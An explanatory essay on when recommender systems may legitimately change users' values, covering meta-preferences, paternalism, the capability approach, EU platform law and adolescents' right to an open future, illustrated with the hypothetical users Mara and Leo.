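The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A platform that protected Mara from all influence by showing her the same mix of videos for ten years would also interfere with her, since she might never see anything that could change her mind.

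One way to draw the line is by how much people direct a change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. Callard's student directs hers. She goes to the music class because she senses something worth learning to value, and she can leave. A cult member whose group uses drugs and isolation to instil the same love of music has far less control. Mara is closer to the student because nobody is holding her, but she didn't set out to change.

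"Able to stop" has two meanings. After two hundred evenings, Mara can still unfollow every climber, but she may no longer want to. A serious test would therefore also check whether she still comes across other ways of spending her Saturdays, still sees the friends who might question the new hobby, and still has the attention to think about it.

This test can't be absolute either. Having a child and training for a career are both hard to reverse, but people do both autonomously. The test works better as a reason to demand more justification for influence that is harder to undo. If a change will be nearly permanent, the person should know about it beforehand and choose it. If Mara can easily drop an interest next month, a platform needs less justification for having encouraged it.

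### Asking how people may be changed

Ashton and Franklin think platforms can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones just by measuring how far a person has moved from a baseline, because some people like the way a feed is changing them. The platform needs to know their meta-preferences, which here include second-order desires such as Mara's wish not to want gossip. The simplest meta-preferences produce four combinations, shown here with examples from Mara's life.

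| | She likes something | She dislikes something |
|---|---|---|
| **She approves of her reaction** | "Righteous pleasure": she enjoys a novel and is glad she does | "Righteous hatred": she can't stand cruel prank videos and is glad she can't |
| **She disapproves of it** | "Guilty pleasure": she enjoys gossip and wishes she didn't | "Guilty hatred": she dislikes exercise and wishes she liked it |

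A guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily call for action. Mara might feel slightly ashamed of enjoying gossip but not want to give it up. Ashton and Franklin therefore distinguish how people feel about a preference from whether they want to have it in future. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes.

People also have preferences about how they are changed. Mara might be happy for a documentary to win her over to climbing but object if a system got the same result by targeting her on her loneliest evenings. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system able to predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask permission first. They compare this with film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. A platform could also show users the tastes it has inferred, so that someone whose feed has filled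 with 1970s musicals could reply that this was a passing mood.

The proposal has platforms ask the right person at the right time, before a change can influence whether she approves of it. But it relies on forecasts that platforms can't yet make well. Mara also wouldn't want to answer a question before each of a hundred clips, and she could nearly always truthfully say yes, since a single clip hardly changes anyone. Permission would have to cover patterns, such as a month of mostly climbing clips.

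The thesis *What do you want to want?* (2022) tested a related mechanism on simulated users, who could correct their recommendations to fit how they wanted to change. Their preferences moved in the intended direction, but the recommendations became less accurate, and both the recommendations and the users' preferences became much more alike. A simulation can't show that real people would react this way, but the result suggests that letting each person steer their recommendations may not produce a varied population.

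The objections are stronger when a person's meta-preferences are unsettled. Mara doesn't know whether she wants to become a person who loves climbing. If the platform asks, she may say yes because it sounds healthy, and the platform will then treat her guess as permission to show her a year of videos. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. They also point out that deciding what counts as someone's better judgment requires a meta-preference. One person trusts what they conclude after a quiet hour of thought, while another feels most truly themselves when carried away. So the platform can't resolve Mara's uncertainty by working out what she would want after reflection, because she may not have decided how much reflection should count.

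However, Mara may be surer about which methods of influence she accepts than about which result she wants. She can say, without knowing whether she wants to climb, that she doesn't want anyone to use her loneliness, wants to hear about large changes to her feed, and wants to be able to stop. This seems the most valuable part of Ashton and Franklin's idea for people who don't know who they want to become.

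Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could alter people's meta-preferences and then change their other preferences with their permission. After a year of pleasant evenings, Mara might tick a box that says "just show me whatever you think is best". Holding her to her first answers would prevent this, but it would bring back the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. A more moderate rule would let her tighten the limits at once, but loosen them only after a delay and somewhere outside the feed. This would make it harder for the system to act on consent she gave on impulse, but it wouldn't address a slow change in how much she trusts the platform.

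### Whose judgment should count?

Many people would object that a company has no business improving its users. An adult has the right to run her own life even if she is unwise, inconsistent or tired. This is why philosophers treat basic autonomy as a barrier to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. If Mara taps on gossip and the platform gives her an essay because it predicts that a better Mara would prefer one, it has replaced her judgment with its own. The platform may predict badly, it makes money from the outcome, and she can't argue with it. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) adds that when designers build recommenders for social benefit, they still decide what is good for people.

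The opposing argument is that giving Mara gossip is also a decision about what is good for her. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It’s Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, point out that a company that relies on engagement metrics already treats whatever people watch as best for them. The company also works to make the videos as engaging as possible, so it helps create the wants it then claims to respect. On this view, every feed on offer reflects someone else's judgment.

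Both sides have a point, though supporters of the second argument sometimes overstate it. A platform has to choose some default, but that doesn't make every choice equally respectful. If Mara has asked for more novels, the platform follows her judgment by showing them, even when she would tap on gossip, so the charge of paternalism is weak. The charge is serious if she has asked for gossip and gets novels, because the platform is then overriding her.

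When Mara has no view, the company has no judgment of hers to override, but nothing authorises it to choose for her either. Libertarian paternalism, which Thaler and Sunstein defend, doesn't settle what the company should do. As Franklin and colleagues describe it, influence is acceptable when it guides people towards their own goals without changing those goals, and Mara is still forming hers.

Some proposals would leave more of the decision with the user. The platform could favour changes that are easy to reverse, for instance by letting her restore last month's feed with one tap. This would help if she regrets a change, but it wouldn't restore her earlier tastes, so it would do little if she has come to like the change.

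A platform could also disclose its aims, with a label such as "this feed tries to keep you watching" or "this feed tries to match what you told us in March". If Susser and colleagues are right, people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide. But people can know what a system is for without knowing how it will affect them, and Mara would probably stop noticing the label within a week.

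Offering several feeds with different aims would let users disagree with the company about what is good for them. But few people change their settings, so most would still see the feed the company chose as the default. Users also need some idea of what they want in order to choose between a feed for learning and a feed for relaxing, and a person who has spent years with one feed may judge the others by standards they learned from using it.

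Sgarro and Ramachandran prefer the capability approach, which they take from Amartya Sen. It judges a situation by what people are really able to do and be, not by what they pick or how satisfied they say they are. A designer using it would ask whether Mara can find out about other ways to live, keep in touch with her friends without scrolling for an hour, and move to another platform without losing them. These questions make sense even if she has no settled preferences, but somebody still has to decide which abilities matter. Sgarro and Ramachandran want people to decide this through public deliberation, and they think the approach suits social media better than most products.

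Ekstrand and colleagues would organise such deliberation by making users, creators and others whom the system affects full partners in setting its goals and judging the results. At present, designers usually choose the goals and users only supply data for testing. Sharing these decisions would weaken the complaint that a company is imposing its own values, but the people with time to attend workshops may not want what Mara wants, and she might find a committee of strangers imposing its values on her instead.

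EU law gives Mara a way out of personalisation and some protection against the worst methods, but it does little about gradual changes in what she cares about. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means analysing personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. Platforms must also explain the main parameters of their recommenders, and may not show minors advertisements based on profiling. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation where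 this has the same effects. In the 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues discuss, the ban on techniques covered only subliminal ones. A slow drift into climbing would be unlikely to count as significant harm, and a feed without profiling still has to choose what to show her first.

### Adolescents

The case for letting people run their own lives is weaker for adolescents than for adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that young children lack autonomy, which is part of why adults may make decisions for them. Adolescents are somewhere between young children and adults. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, which makes novelty and approval matter more to them. A feed may therefore change their preferences more easily, at an age when they have fewer established commitments to help them resist it.

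In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. They can't yet exercise some of the rights they will have as adults, such as choosing a career or a religion. Adults hold these rights in trust, and can violate them by closing off the choices before the child is old enough to make them.

Suppose a fourteen-year-old named Leo gets a feed full of climbing videos. If he keeps up with school and his friends, he will still have most of his options at eighteen, plus a hobby. If his feed fills with extreme dieting, or with videos telling him that education is for fools, he could lose his health or leave school without qualifications. On Feinberg's view, the second feed is much more objectionable than the first, even if Leo enjoys both equally and is glad of both later.

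Taken literally, the right would be impossible to respect. A child who practises the violin every day has less time for football, and one who tries everything for a week may never get good enough at anything to make it a real option. It is more plausible as a right to keep the abilities that later choices depend on, such as concentrating, reading, looking after oneself and questioning what other people say. That would give a platform a reason not to keep Leo up until two in the morning, whatever he was watching.

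Feinberg also saw that adults can't find out what the grown-up Leo will want and raise him accordingly, because his upbringing will partly determine what he wants. He thought parents should work with the child's own inclinations as they emerge, and let the child make more of the decisions with age. A feed that follows Leo's taps only partly follows his own inclinations, because the taps also reflect what his classmates are watching and what the platform showed him last month.

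Parents know Leo better than a platform does and don't earn money from his attention, so there is a good case for giving them some control. But if Leo is working out whether he is gay and his parents would punish him for it, showing them his feed or letting them remove every related video could close off part of his future. Limiting the platform's methods carries less of this risk. A platform can turn off autoplay at night and refuse to use signs of distress to choose what to show him, without telling his parents what he watches or deciding who he should become. These limits don't settle which videos he should see, though, and a fourteen-year-old will sometimes be drawn to things that a responsible adult has good reason to keep from him.
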